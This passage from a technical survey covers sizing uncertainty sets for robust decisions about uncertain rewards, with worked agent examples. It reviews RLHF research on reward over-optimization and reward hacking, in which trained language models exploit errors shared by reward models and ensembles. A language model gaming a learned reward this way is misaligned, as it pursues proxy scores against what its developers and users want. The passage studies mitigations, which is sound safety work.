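The mean can also improve. In a robust logistic regression fitted to data on 569 breast tumours, $\delta=0.2$ raised the estimated log-likelihood by 1.1% and cut its variance by 33%. At $\delta=0.4$, the log-likelihood was about the same as without robustness, and the variance was almost 40% lower.

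### Worst-case sensitivity

Variance is the right measure of spread for a small KL ball, but other sets control other kinds of spread. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, work out which. Let $m$ be a policy's nominal mean and $w(r)$ its worst-case value over a set of size $r$. Its *worst-case sensitivity* is

$$S=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{m-w(r)}{g(r)},$$

where $g(r)$ is $\sqrt r$ for KL divergence and $r$ for the other sets below. It measures how fast the worst case falls as the set starts to grow. For small sets, $w(r)\approx m-g(r)\,S$, so maximizing the worst case means trading the mean against the sensitivity.

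The table gives the sensitivities of A, B and the earlier policy D, which was worth 4.8, 6.8 and 24.8 and had the same mean and standard deviation as A. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| What the set allows | Sensitivity | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence up to $r$ | $\sqrt2$ × standard deviation | 8.3 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| Changes in the weights adding up to $r$ | Half the range | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
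| A share $r$ of the weight goes to the worst candidate | Mean minus lowest value | 17.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Each weight rises by at most a fraction $r$ | Highest value minus mean | 2.6 | 0.8 | 17.4 |

In the last row, every weight may rise by at most 10%, and the worst case is 7.14 for A and 5.66 for D. The agent would reject D because it does unusually well under $R_3$ and choose A, which does very badly there. Gotoh and colleagues point out that an unsuitable set can lead to a decision that is less robust, by another measure, than the ordinary one.

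In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), Gotoh, Kim and Lim argue that reducing sensitivity should be a goal alongside reducing expected cost. They object that users fix confidence levels such as 95% without looking at the data or the decision, and that tuning a set for expected cost alone ignores the benefit of caution. They use the frontier to choose the set's size and to identify problems where robustness greatly raises expected cost and changing the problem itself would help more. In their inventory example, contracts for returning stock reduce the sensitivity directly. For the agent, the large sacrifice required to move from B to C is similarly a reason to look for another policy or ask an overseer about $R_3$ before enlarging the set.

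Sensitivity describes only very small sets, however, and none of the four in the table guards against a candidate missing from the list.

### When plain averaging cannot be beaten

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, gives a reason to doubt that hedging improves decisions. He measures a decision by its *optimality gap*, the difference between its true expected result and that of the best possible decision. The gap varies with the sample, so he compares distributions of gaps. He proves that, for large samples, adding robustness cannot improve on optimizing the sample average under any penalty that rises with the gap at a constant or increasing rate, such as the average gap or the average squared gap.

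To see why, suppose the baker uses her record to choose how many loaves to bake, and is equally likely to choose 150 or 170 when 160 is best. Either error costs her \$1.25 a day. If she now bakes five fewer loaves to be safe, she bakes 145 or 165 and loses \$2.81 or \$0.31, which averages \$1.56. The average loss rises because the loss grows with the square of the distance from 160, so baking five fewer loaves adds more to the loss when she was already baking too few than it saves when she was baking too many.

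More generally, the error of the ordinary decision is about $Y/\sqrt n$, where $Y$ is normally distributed around zero, and a set of size $\lambda$ adds a shift $\lambda K$. (For a KL ball, $\lambda$ is the square root of the radius.) Near the optimum, the gap is

$$\tfrac12\Big(\frac{Y}{\sqrt n}+\lambda K\Big)^{\!\top} H\Big(\frac{Y}{\sqrt n}+\lambda K\Big),$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the expected result curves. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the shift makes no difference in the limit. If it shrinks more slowly, the shift dominates and the gap is larger. At the same rate, the shift adds a positive constant and some noise that averages to zero.

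The theorem needs these conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from the distribution that will determine the decision's results.
- The sample is large compared with the number of quantities the decision-maker has to choose.
- The chosen decision varies smoothly with the data and with the size of the set.
- The set shrinks to the nominal distribution alone when its size goes to zero, and its size does go to zero as data accumulates.

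A technical condition also excludes shifts that do not affect the result. Lam applies the theorem to balls based on smooth φ-divergences, to Wasserstein balls for convex losses, and to penalties such as ridge regression's. Moment sets fail the last condition, but this is not an advantage because their decisions may never approach the best one, as in the example of the baker's 130 loaves.

Ridge regression can reduce the average error without contradicting the theorem. Lam explains that this gain is of order $1/n^2$, while the gap itself is of order $1/n$. The gain therefore becomes negligible in large samples, much like the improvement from a positive $\rho$.

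The result of Gotoh and his co-authors also holds, because they measure something different from Lam. Their variance includes random variation in the next day's demand, while the optimality gap compares only expected profits. Lam's comparison therefore includes the \$1.25 difference in expected profit but not the 10% fall in variance from baking 150 loaves.

With a small sample, the terms the theorem neglects can be as large as the ones it keeps, so we cannot use it to decide whether an agent with 80 cases should hedge. The theorem is also of little use when the future differs from the record. Suppose demand next month will be between 0 and 175 loaves, so that baking 140 is best, but the baker's record still leads her to bake 150 or 170. She loses an average of \$7.14 a day, and baking five fewer loaves reduces this to \$4.64. The cut helps because her errors no longer average to zero and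 she now bakes too many loaves. If demand had risen instead, the cut would have increased her loss.

An agent whose concepts have splintered is in this second position, because its resolved cases come from before the change. An agent that keeps facing the same kind of situation is closer to Lam's setting, even though a choice among three policies isn't smooth. If the nominal weights in the running example are right, the sample average nearly always picks A, and an agent that chooses B to be safe loses 1.2 each time.

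### Value or regret

So far the agent has guarded against a low value. It could instead guard against regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward. Suppose the agent also discovers a policy F, worth 0 under $R_1$ and $R_2$ and 12 under $R_3$. The table gives the regrets before and after it discovers F.

| | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_3$ | Worst | $R_3$, with F | Worst, with F |
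|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 22 | 22 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | **3** | 10 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 | **9** |
| F | 10 | 8 | – | – | 0 | 10 |

Without F, an agent that uses regret takes B, while the plain minimum gives C. Doing nothing is the safest choice under $R_3$, but it gives up 7 if $R_1$ is right, and worst-case value does not count that loss. Regret also does not depend on arbitrary added constants. Adding 20 to every value under $R_3$ changed the plain minimum's choice from C to A, but it leaves every regret unchanged. Multiplying the values under $R_3$ does change the regrets, so the agent still has to decide how much is at stake under each candidate.

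Regret is not simply a way of reaching the compromise, though. Over a KL ball, the agent can take the largest regret that any weighting in the ball produces:

| Agent guards against | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | up to 0.031 | 0.031 to 1.30 | above 1.30 |
| High regret | up to about 0.28 | above 0.28 | never |

At the chi-squared radius of 0.037, A's worst-case regret is about 0.1 and B's is 2.2, so the agent takes A if it minimizes worst-case regret, whereas it would take B if it maximized worst-case value. A's regret is low because A is the best or nearly the best policy under every weighting in the ball. Switching from value to regret makes this agent bolder at every size where the switch changes its choice, even though A's −10 was the reason for guarding against $R_3$.

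A more basic objection to regret is that adding a policy can change the agent's choice between existing ones. Once policy F is available, the worst-case regrets of A, B, C and F are 22, 10, 9 and 10, so the agent switches from B to C, although nothing about B or C has changed. Under worst-case value, an extra policy can change the choice only by being chosen itself. Under regret, an agent that keeps thinking of new policies might switch back and forth between old ones, and anyone able to suggest policies could steer it without suggesting a good one.

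The switch makes the agent's choice between B and C depend on how thoroughly it has searched for policies it will not use. That seems a poor basis for the choice, even if F shows how much there was to gain under $R_3$.

The objection is weaker for a smaller set. F is the best policy only if $R_3$ has a weight above 0.375, and no KL ball with a radius below about 0.27 contains such a weighting. F therefore cannot affect any other policy's regret in a ball that small. With the full list, any weight is possible, so the objection applies fully.

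### Regret in training a language model

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply regret to the training of language models. They start from the known problem of over-optimization, in which the learned reward model's score keeps rising during training while a better judge's score rises and then falls.

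For each prompt, they treat every possible response as an option with a learned score $\hat\rho_i$, to which the model gives probability $\pi_i$. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of distributions over reward functions, centered on the learned one. The distance between two reward functions is the sum of the absolute differences in their scores for that prompt's responses. Since only mean rewards matter, the ball effectively allows the scores to be wrong by a total of at most $\delta$, the *budget*.

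The worst case then has a simple form. Regret relative to always giving response $i$ is largest when the opponent spends the whole budget on raising that response's score. This adds $\delta$ to the alternative but also $\delta\pi_i$ to the model, which sometimes gives response $i$ itself. The worst-case regret is therefore

$$\max_i\{\hat\rho_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\}-\sum_j\pi_j\hat\rho_j .$$

The worst-case value is $\sum_j\pi_j\hat\rho_j-\delta\max_j\pi_j$, because there the opponent lowers the score of the model's most frequent response. Take three responses with scores 3, 2.5 and 0:

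| Budget | Probabilities that minimize regret | Probabilities that maximize worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Both rules spread the probability out as the budget grows, but the regret rule keeps more of it on high-scoring responses. Neither rule has a safe option like policy C, because the opponent can change the score of any response, including a refusal. With a very large budget, both would choose at random among all possible texts.

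Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule does at least as well as the value rule if the true reward ranks the responses in the same order as the learned one. This is only limited support for the regret rule, because when the ranking is right, always giving the top response is best and no hedging is needed. The theorem shows that the regret rule then loses no more reward to hedging than the value rule does, but not that it protects better when the ranking is wrong.

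Their other argument is that regret leaves out risks that the alternatives share. The earlier policies G and H, with feature totals of $(8,1)$ and $(5,2)$, both depend mostly on the first feature, so lowering its coefficient hurts both. The penalty for regret uses the length of the difference between their totals, 3.16, instead of G's full length of 8.06. With Euclidean distances, an agent minimizing worst-case regret keeps G up to a radius of about 2.24, then switches to H. It never chooses to do nothing, even when its set includes rewards under which both policies do harm. The agent maximizing worst-case value stopped acting at a radius of 1.11.

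### A budget that grows with drift

The budget has two parts. For the first, Wang and colleagues take a small pilot sample of prompts, let the untrained model answer them, and score the answers with both the reward model and a stronger judge. The typical total difference between the two sets of scores gives the starting budget $\delta_0$. They then enlarge it for each prompt as the model being trained, $\pi$, moves away from the initial model, $\pi_0$:

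$$\delta=\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The reason for the second part is an inequality closely related to the dual formula for KL balls. If $h$ is the size of the reward model's error on a response, then for every $\lambda>0$

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[h]\le\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\ln\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big).$$

The last term depends only on the initial model, so it stays fixed while the KL term grows during training. The inequality justifies a budget that rises with drift but does not determine $\alpha$, which is tuned on held-out prompts. The idea is attractive for an agent because the set grows as the agent moves away from situations where someone checked its reward.

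The algorithm cannot list every possible response, so it samples a group for each prompt. It adds a bonus to the group's scores before an otherwise standard update, favoring responses that score well but that the model rarely gives. A "hard" version gives the whole bonus to one response in the group, and a "soft" version divides it among them.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with the training reward model on 85.7% of response pairs. The table gives the highest improvement in the judge's score over the initial model during training, and the improvement in the training reward at that point, averaged over five runs.

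| Method | Judge's reward at its peak | Training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing budget | **1.43** | 2.53 |
| GRPO (no robustness) | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO (no robustness) | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

GRPO and PPO are standard training algorithms, and the regret method is a modification of GRPO. The worst-case value method performed worst of all the methods, including two other precautions that scored 0.96 and 0.87. It had the same budget information as the regret method, so its caution hurt performance more than over-optimization did.

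The hard version of regret beat worst-case value by 0.38 but did worse than both algorithms without robustness. Guarding against regret instead of low value therefore seems to help, but in this test robustness became worthwhile only with the soft bonus and the growing budget as well. Wang and colleagues tested these two changes separately, and each improved the results.

The evidence comes from one small model, and the judge is a learned reward model. The judge never scored responses for the training updates, but it was used to help set the starting budget and tune the other settings, and then to measure the result. The judge and the reward model used in training are both DeBERTa models, so they may share errors that this test cannot detect.

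## How reward sets have been sized so far

Wang and colleagues sized their set with a pilot sample and a stronger judge. Other researchers who guard against uncertain rewards or preferences have mostly relied on answers to questions, records of past decisions, statistical confidence regions, or collections of separately trained reward models. None of these practices starts from a break-even size, and only two attach a probability to the set.

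### Answers to pairwise questions

*Preference robust optimization* is DRO's counterpart for unknown preferences. The decision-maker knows the probabilities but not the utility function, which gives the value of each outcome, and makes the decision that does best under the worst utility function in a set. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Liu, Chen and Xu, 2021) traces this approach to Armbruster and Delage, who argued that answers to a few questions rarely determine a utility function, so it is risky to fit one curve to the answers and ignore other plausible curves nearby.

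Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, build the set from general assumptions, such as that more is never worse, and from choices between pairs of lotteries. Suppose the first lottery gives outcome $z_j$ with probability $a_j$ and the second gives it with probability $b_j$. A person who prefers the first must have a utility function $u$ with

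$$\sum_j (a_j-b_j)\,u(z_j)\ge 0 .$$

This condition is linear in $u$, so each answer cuts the set along a flat boundary and keeps one side.

The same thing works for rewards. Suppose the right reward is a fixed blend of the three candidates in the running example, with $R_1$ and $R_2$ in a two-to-one ratio and an unknown share on $R_3$. An overseer compares policies, and the agent keeps every share that fits her answers:

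| Overseer's answers | Possible shares of $R_3$ | Worst case for A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | −10 | 2 | **3** |
| A is better than C | 0 to 0.33 | 3.0 | **5.1** | 3 |
| A is also better than B | 0 to 0.18 | **5.8** | **5.8** | 3 |

After one answer, the agent switches from doing nothing to taking B. After the second, it takes A, because A and B tie at a share of 0.18 and A is better at every smaller share. Nobody had to choose a radius, and the set is certain to contain the right reward if every answer and general assumption is correct.

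A single wrong answer breaks this guarantee. Suppose the true share is 0.1, but the overseer mistakenly says that C is better than A, which leaves shares from 0.33 to 1. If she then correctly says that A is better than B, the share must also be below 0.18, so the set is empty. Wu and colleagues rule this out by assuming consistent answers, but they note that real answers may contain errors.

An empty set at least reveals the mistake. If the agent had instead asked her to compare B with C, she would have correctly answered B, and shares from 0.33 to 0.79 would have remained in the set. The agent would then have taken B and lost 1.2 each time, with no contradiction to reveal the mistake.

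A natural repair is to give each answer some tolerance, so that a reward stays in the set even if the preferred policy scores up to a fixed amount worse than the other. For the two contradictory answers above, the smallest common tolerance that leaves anything in the set is 1.22. The set then contains only a share of 0.26, and the agent takes B. Including the true share of 0.1 would require a tolerance of 4.4. So when answers can be wrong, someone still has to choose the size of the set, and the contradictions only give a lower limit for it.

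Another option is a ball around a nominal utility function. Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, use the Kantorovich distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. For two increasing utility functions that both run from 0 to 1, it equals the area between their curves. If a person's nominal utility for amounts from \$0 to \$100 is a straight line, a radius of 5 allows a curve of two straight pieces that gives \$50 a utility of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The ball cannot become empty, but its radius has to be set some other way.

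Liu and colleagues also found an advantage of rectangular sets, which seemed so cautious in the discussion of sequential decisions. If the worst utility function can differ from state to state, a plan that is best at the start remains best later. This can fail when the same function must apply throughout. For example, an unavoidable first step might be worth −5 under one candidate reward and 0 under another, and an optional second step 3 and −1. An agent that uses the plain minimum initially plans to take the second step, because its worst total is −2 with that step and −5 without it. After the first step, if the agent counts only future rewards, it declines the second because the worst outcome is now −1, compared with 0 for stopping. An agent can avoid this reversal without a rectangular set by continuing to count the rewards from steps it has already taken.

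### Decisions people have already made

Asking people questions takes time, but an agent may instead have a record of what they did. For example, a ride-hailing company sees which routes its drivers took but not how much they dislike each road. *Inverse optimization* means looking for coefficients under which the observed decisions would have been best.

*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) shows that a single best fit can be badly wrong, using an example that amounts to a purchasing problem. A job needs 100 units of work. One unit of input 1 supplies 1 unit of work, one unit of input 2 supplies 100, and both inputs really cost 0.71 per unit. Buyers perceive the prices with large errors, so although nearly all of them buy one unit of input 2, about 0.6% buy 100 units of input 1. Both purchases are optimal only if input 2 costs 100 times as much per unit as input 1,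 so with enough data a common fitting method estimates that price ratio. Every mixture of inputs that completes the job then appears to cost the same, so the method recommends one at random. On average it overspends by 35 on a job that should cost 0.71.

Lin and colleagues replace the single fit with the set of all coefficient vectors within some angle of it. They consider only direction, because a vector's length doesn't affect which decision is best. To choose the angle, they hold out some of the decisions and, for each one, find the smallest angle between the fitted vector and a vector that would make that decision optimal. They then use the conformal rule for held-out cases to pick one of the largest of these angles. Using the resulting set eliminates the overspending in the purchasing example.

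They also simulated 1,000 decision-makers in two larger problems. The table shows how much the set reduced average loss compared with a single best fit, across a range of coverage targets.

| Problem | Unknown coefficients | Loss under the true coefficients | Loss as the decision-makers see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 120 | 20–30% lower | 15–23% lower |
| Choosing items to pack | 10 | 40–57% lower | 14–20% lower |

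Both methods had the same total amount of data. Performance improved quickly as the coverage target rose to about 50%, then stayed level or got slightly worse, so in these problems a 95% set was larger than needed for good decisions. With only 160 decisions to split between fitting and calibration, the set gave no benefit.

The coverage guarantee also means only that, with the chosen probability, the set contains *some* coefficients that make the next person's decision optimal. These need not be the true coefficients. For example, the agent choosing between G, H and doing nothing had nominal coefficients $(1,0.5)$. If the true coefficients are $(1,-3)$, G is worth 5 and H is worth −1, so the overseer picks G. The nominal coefficients also favor G, so this case counts as an angle of zero, although the two coefficient vectors are 98 degrees apart. A long record of such cases would give a very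 narrow set, and the agent would learn nothing about the second feature until that feature mattered to a decision.

Misperceptions that people share are another problem. If most drivers overestimate the delay on the same road, calibrating on their routes cannot correct the error. The bound Lin and colleagues prove on the true loss therefore gets worse as the average perception moves away from the truth.

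### Ellipsoids around fitted rewards

Developers of language models usually have data from people comparing two responses. They commonly assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(\Delta)=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the first response's reward minus the second's. Under this model a strange choice counts as noise, so it moves the estimate a little instead of ruling out every candidate reward.

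Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features with coefficients $\theta$, and let $x_i$ be the difference in features between the two options in comparison $i$. The *maximum likelihood estimate* $\hat\theta$ makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. By standard large-sample theory, an approximate 95% confidence set for $\theta$ is the ellipsoid

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top M\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\chi^2_{d,\,0.95},\qquad M=\sum_i \sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

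where $\sigma_i=\sigma(\hat\theta\cdot x_i)$. A policy with feature totals $F$ then has a worst-case value of

$$\hat\theta\cdot F-\sqrt{\chi^2_{d,\,0.95}}\;\sqrt{F^\top M^{-1}F}.$$

This is again a mean minus a multiple of a standard deviation. Four times as many comparisons of the same kind would halve the penalty. A comparison with an obvious answer adds little to $M$, because $\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$ is then close to zero.

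How far the ellipsoid extends in a direction depends on how many comparisons tested that direction. Suppose the agent finds a policy J with feature totals $(5,10)$, and the estimate from 400 comparisons is again $(1,0.5)$. In each comparison, the options differed by one unit of a single feature.

| Comparisons about feature 1 and feature 2 | Worst case for G | Worst case for J |
|---|---|---|
| 360 and 40 | **6.0** | 1.9 |
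| 200 and 200 | 5.4 | **5.9** |

J has an estimated value of 10 and G has 8.5, so an agent without a set of candidate rewards chooses J in both rows. This is risky in the first row, because half of J's estimated value comes from a feature that only 40 comparisons tested.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) that a policy that maximizes the estimated reward can fail even when the estimate is good. If the policy instead maximizes the worst-case reward over a confidence set, its loss shrinks at a nearly optimal rate, provided the comparisons cover the relevant directions well enough. This is consistent with Lam's theorem that hedging cannot beat the sample average in large samples. Lam's theorem keeps the problem fixed as the sample grows, but for any given number of comparisons there are problems in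 which too few of them concern the feature that matters.

Coverage fails in CoinRun, because comparisons between runs on its original levels would not show whether getting the coin or getting to the right was worth more. The ellipsoid would be infinitely long in the direction that trades the value of one goal against the other. This is useful because the set is then widest where the concept splinters. But any policy that achieves one goal without the other would have a worst case of minus infinity, so the agent would also need limits on the coefficients. If it required both to be nonnegative and to add up to 1, it would again be taking the plain minimum over the two candidates.

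The ellipsoid also assumes a fixed set of features. Zhu and colleagues point out that in InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human comparisons, the features can change while the reward model is being trained. The formula doesn't account for error from these changes or from missing features.

### Ensembles of reward models

A large reward model has too many parameters for such an ellipsoid to be practical, so developers use an ensemble of reward models as the set. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this approach. It optimized responses against an ensemble and scored the results with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment. It combined the members' scores by the mean, the minimum, and a rule that lowers the score when members disagree. All three are special cases of the KL formula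 described earlier. An ensemble almost always beat a single reward model.

The size of the benefit depended on the optimization method. One method drew up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With this method, neither the minimum nor the disagreement rule led to over-optimization, but the mean did when a quarter of the training labels were noisy. With the training algorithm PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the initial model. The ensemble alone was therefore too small a set for PPO.

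*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, but some kinds of reward hacking persisted even in the separately pretrained ensembles, because every member made the same type of error.

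Ensembles stay small partly because larger ones need more computing resources. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, calculated that ten separate reward models would need about 90 gigabytes of storage. They instead attached ten small output layers, or *heads*, to one shared model, which reduced the storage to 9.34 gigabytes. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three heads on a shared model with three full models and finds similar gold reward. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that members with their own LoRA adapters (small trainable additions throughout the network) resisted reward hacking better than members that differ only in the final layer. Members that share more of the network may also share more errors, which would explain this result.

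### Shared errors

Suppose each member's error is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a model of this kind to show how quickly extra members stop helping. The average of $m$ members is as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$.

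*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives an idea of how large $\rho$ can be, although it studies language models solving reasoning problems, not reward models. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. At these correlations, even an unlimited number of members is equivalent to only 1.5, 1.9 and 2.1 independent ones, respectively.

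The size of a reward set depends on how much of its members' error shows up as disagreement. Each member's error has a shared part with variance $\rho s^2$ and an individual part with variance $(1-\rho)s^2$, and only the individual part makes members disagree. If $\rho=0.68$, the standard deviation across members is about 57% of the standard deviation of their errors, whether there are three members or a hundred. Adding members makes the estimate of disagreement more precise but does not increase the disagreement itself, so a penalty based on it stays too small.

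The lowest score in the set keeps falling as members are added, but slowly. The table gives the probability that this score is no higher than the true reward.

| Correlation of errors | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.47 | 76% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.68 | 70% | 84% | 95% |

At the highest correlation, an ensemble of ten falls well short of 95% coverage for a single response. These figures also assume that the errors did not influence which response the policy gave. Training makes a policy favor responses that all members overrate, so coverage will be lower on a trained policy's responses.

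Developers could try to make the members disagree more, but this can make each member worse. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that gave language models a bonus during training for differing from one another. Their predictions spread out 2.3 to 2.7 times as much, but the individual models got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit of the extra spread. The experiment measured how well the models predicted, not how much protection a reward set gives. A reward set might therefore still gain something from the extra spread, though much of it came from worse members.

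Which members an ensemble contains can matter more than how many. In *LLMs as a Jury*, dropping either Qwen or DeepSeek from a panel of four language models raised its accuracy on a mathematics competition from 70% to 77%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a pilot with two judges and warns that the pilot cannot separate the effect of adding a member from the effect of that particular member. It proposes a larger test with one, two, four or more judges that differ in fine-tuning seed, pretraining seed or architecture, to measure how their errors correlate on the responses the policy produces. Until someone runs such a test on reward models, the number of members is not a reliable measure of the set's size.

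The problem is worse for an agent whose concepts have splintered. Ten reward models trained on CoinRun's original levels could all learn to reward going right. They would agree closely, but the set would not contain a reward for getting the coin.

### Softening the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, consider the pure minimum too conservative and too dependent on which rewards happen to be in the set. They maximize

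$$\lambda\,V(\pi,\hat R)+(1-\lambda)\min_i V(\pi,R_i),$$

where $\hat R$ is a nominal reward and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. This equals the worst case over all distributions that put at least $\lambda$ of the weight on the nominal reward, so $1-\lambda$ plays the part of a radius. In the running example, with the agent's mean reward as $\hat R$, the agent takes B for every $\lambda$ between about 0.24 and 0.91.

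Their reward model has five heads, each of which gives a mean and a standard deviation. The nominal reward for a response comes from the head with the smallest standard deviation. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with six values of $\lambda$ and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Compared with using the nominal reward alone, average accuracy changed as follows:

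| $\lambda$ | After 200 training steps | After 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +1.40% | +2.03% |
| 0.4 | +0.99% | +2.42% |

In a related test, training on the lowest of the five scores beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Yan and his co-authors suggest that a prompt usually has several good responses, so missing one does less harm than pursuing a bad one. That argument is weaker for an agent with only one good option. The gains are also small, and the researchers found good values of $\lambda$ by trying several, so the experiment does not provide a rule for choosing one in a new setting.

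Banerjee and Gopalan penalize the policy for moving away from the initial model. The penalty for each response grows with the variance of the ten reward heads' scores, so the policy can move further where the heads agree. In their theory, the reward set is in effect an ellipsoid around the estimated rewards of all prompt–response pairs. To cover every true reward at once, its radius has to grow with the square root of the number of pairs. With a million pairs, the radius is at least about 1,000 standard deviations, which is too large to be useful. They instead adjust the strength of the penalty until the policies trained with it end up as far from the initial model as ordinary policies do.

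Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, repeated the comparison with more training runs and a slightly different penalty. In both papers they trained GPT-2, a small language model, and scored it with a larger reward model as the judge:

| | Mean reward, ordinary | Mean reward, variance-aware | Variance, ordinary | Variance, variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
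| 2024, 40 policies of each kind | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 2025, 80 policies of each kind | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.012 |

The variance-aware policies gave much more consistent results than the ordinary ones in both experiments. In 2024 they also seemed to lose most of the improvement over the initial model's 0.19, but in 2025 the two means were statistically indistinguishable, so it is still uncertain how much this kind of set lowers the mean. The benefit was clearer, since only 5% of the variance-aware policies in the later experiment did worse than the initial model, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones.

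Banerjee and colleagues also found a lower risk in six other combinations of models, though in one the risk fell only from 48% to 41%. In those six, a language model gave each response a range of scores. The training reward was a random point in that range, and the "true" reward was its midpoint. The errors were therefore independent and averaged to zero by construction, so these tests could not show how well the method works when all the reward models share the same errors. In Wang and colleagues' regret experiment, penalizing disagreement did worse than using no robustness method.

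The table compares the four practices.

| Practice | Contents of the set | What fixes its size | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions | Every utility function that fits the answers, or a ball around a nominal one | The questions asked, plus any tolerance for mistakes; for a ball, a chosen radius | Certain to contain the truth if all answers and assumptions are right; none for a ball with an arbitrary radius |
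| Observed decisions | Coefficient vectors within an angle of the best fit | A high-ranking angle among held-out decisions | Contains, with the chosen probability, coefficients that make the next decision optimal |
| Confidence ellipsoid | Coefficients close to the estimate from comparisons | The confidence level, and how many comparisons tested each direction | Contains the true coefficients with about the chosen probability if the features and the model of the answers are right |
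| Ensemble | The rewards that several trained models give | The number of members, the differences between them, and a tuned weight or penalty | No coverage guarantee |

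## Choosing a size when no sample can fix it

The agent in the running example has 80 resolved cases, and most of the sizing methods depend on them. An agent whose reward has just splintered may have no resolved cases. It may have plenty of training data, but that data can't help it tell which candidate is right if the candidates gave the same reward in every training situation.

### Odds that never change

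Bayes' rule shows why. For two candidate rewards $R_i$ and $R_j$ and observations $D_1,\dots,D_N$,

$$\frac{\Pr(R_i\mid D)}{\Pr(R_j\mid D)}=\frac{\Pr(R_i)}{\Pr(R_j)}\times\prod_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\Pr(D_t\mid R_i,D_{<t})}{\Pr(D_t\mid R_j,D_{<t})},$$

where $D_{<t}$ stands for the observations before $D_t$. If the two rewards agree in every observed situation, each observation is equally probable under both, and every factor in the product is 1. The odds between the two rewards are then the ones the agent started with, however large $N$ is.

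The weights themselves can still change. Suppose the agent began with weights of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 on $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ and 0.5 on a fourth candidate, which training then ruled out. The first three weights double to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but $R_1$ remains six times as probable as $R_3$.

In CoinRun, for example, with $N=100{,}000$ training levels and two candidates, Ben-Tal's chi-squared rule gives a KL radius of about 0.00002, which would almost fix the weights at their nominal values. But those values would still be the agent's prior, because no level gave evidence about whether the coin or the right-hand side mattered. The $N$ in the rule has to be the number of cases that revealed the right candidate. Here there are none, so the radius is infinite and the agent returns to the plain minimum.

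This argument covers only evidence that is equally probable under both candidates. A note from the game's designer explaining what the coin is for would be more probable under one candidate and could change the odds at once, as could a single answer from an overseer.

### Models that the data could not detect

Economists have a way of sizing sets that looks suited to this problem, because it starts from what the data cannot rule out. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) studies investors who distrust their own model of the economy and want decisions that also work under other models. The paper chooses which other models to consider based on how easily a statistician could tell each one from the investors' own model.

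Suppose she gets $N$ observations from one of the two models, chosen by a fair coin toss, and picks the model under which the data are more probable. Her chance of picking the wrong one is the *detection-error probability*,

$$e=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_0\big[\min(L_N,1)\big],$$

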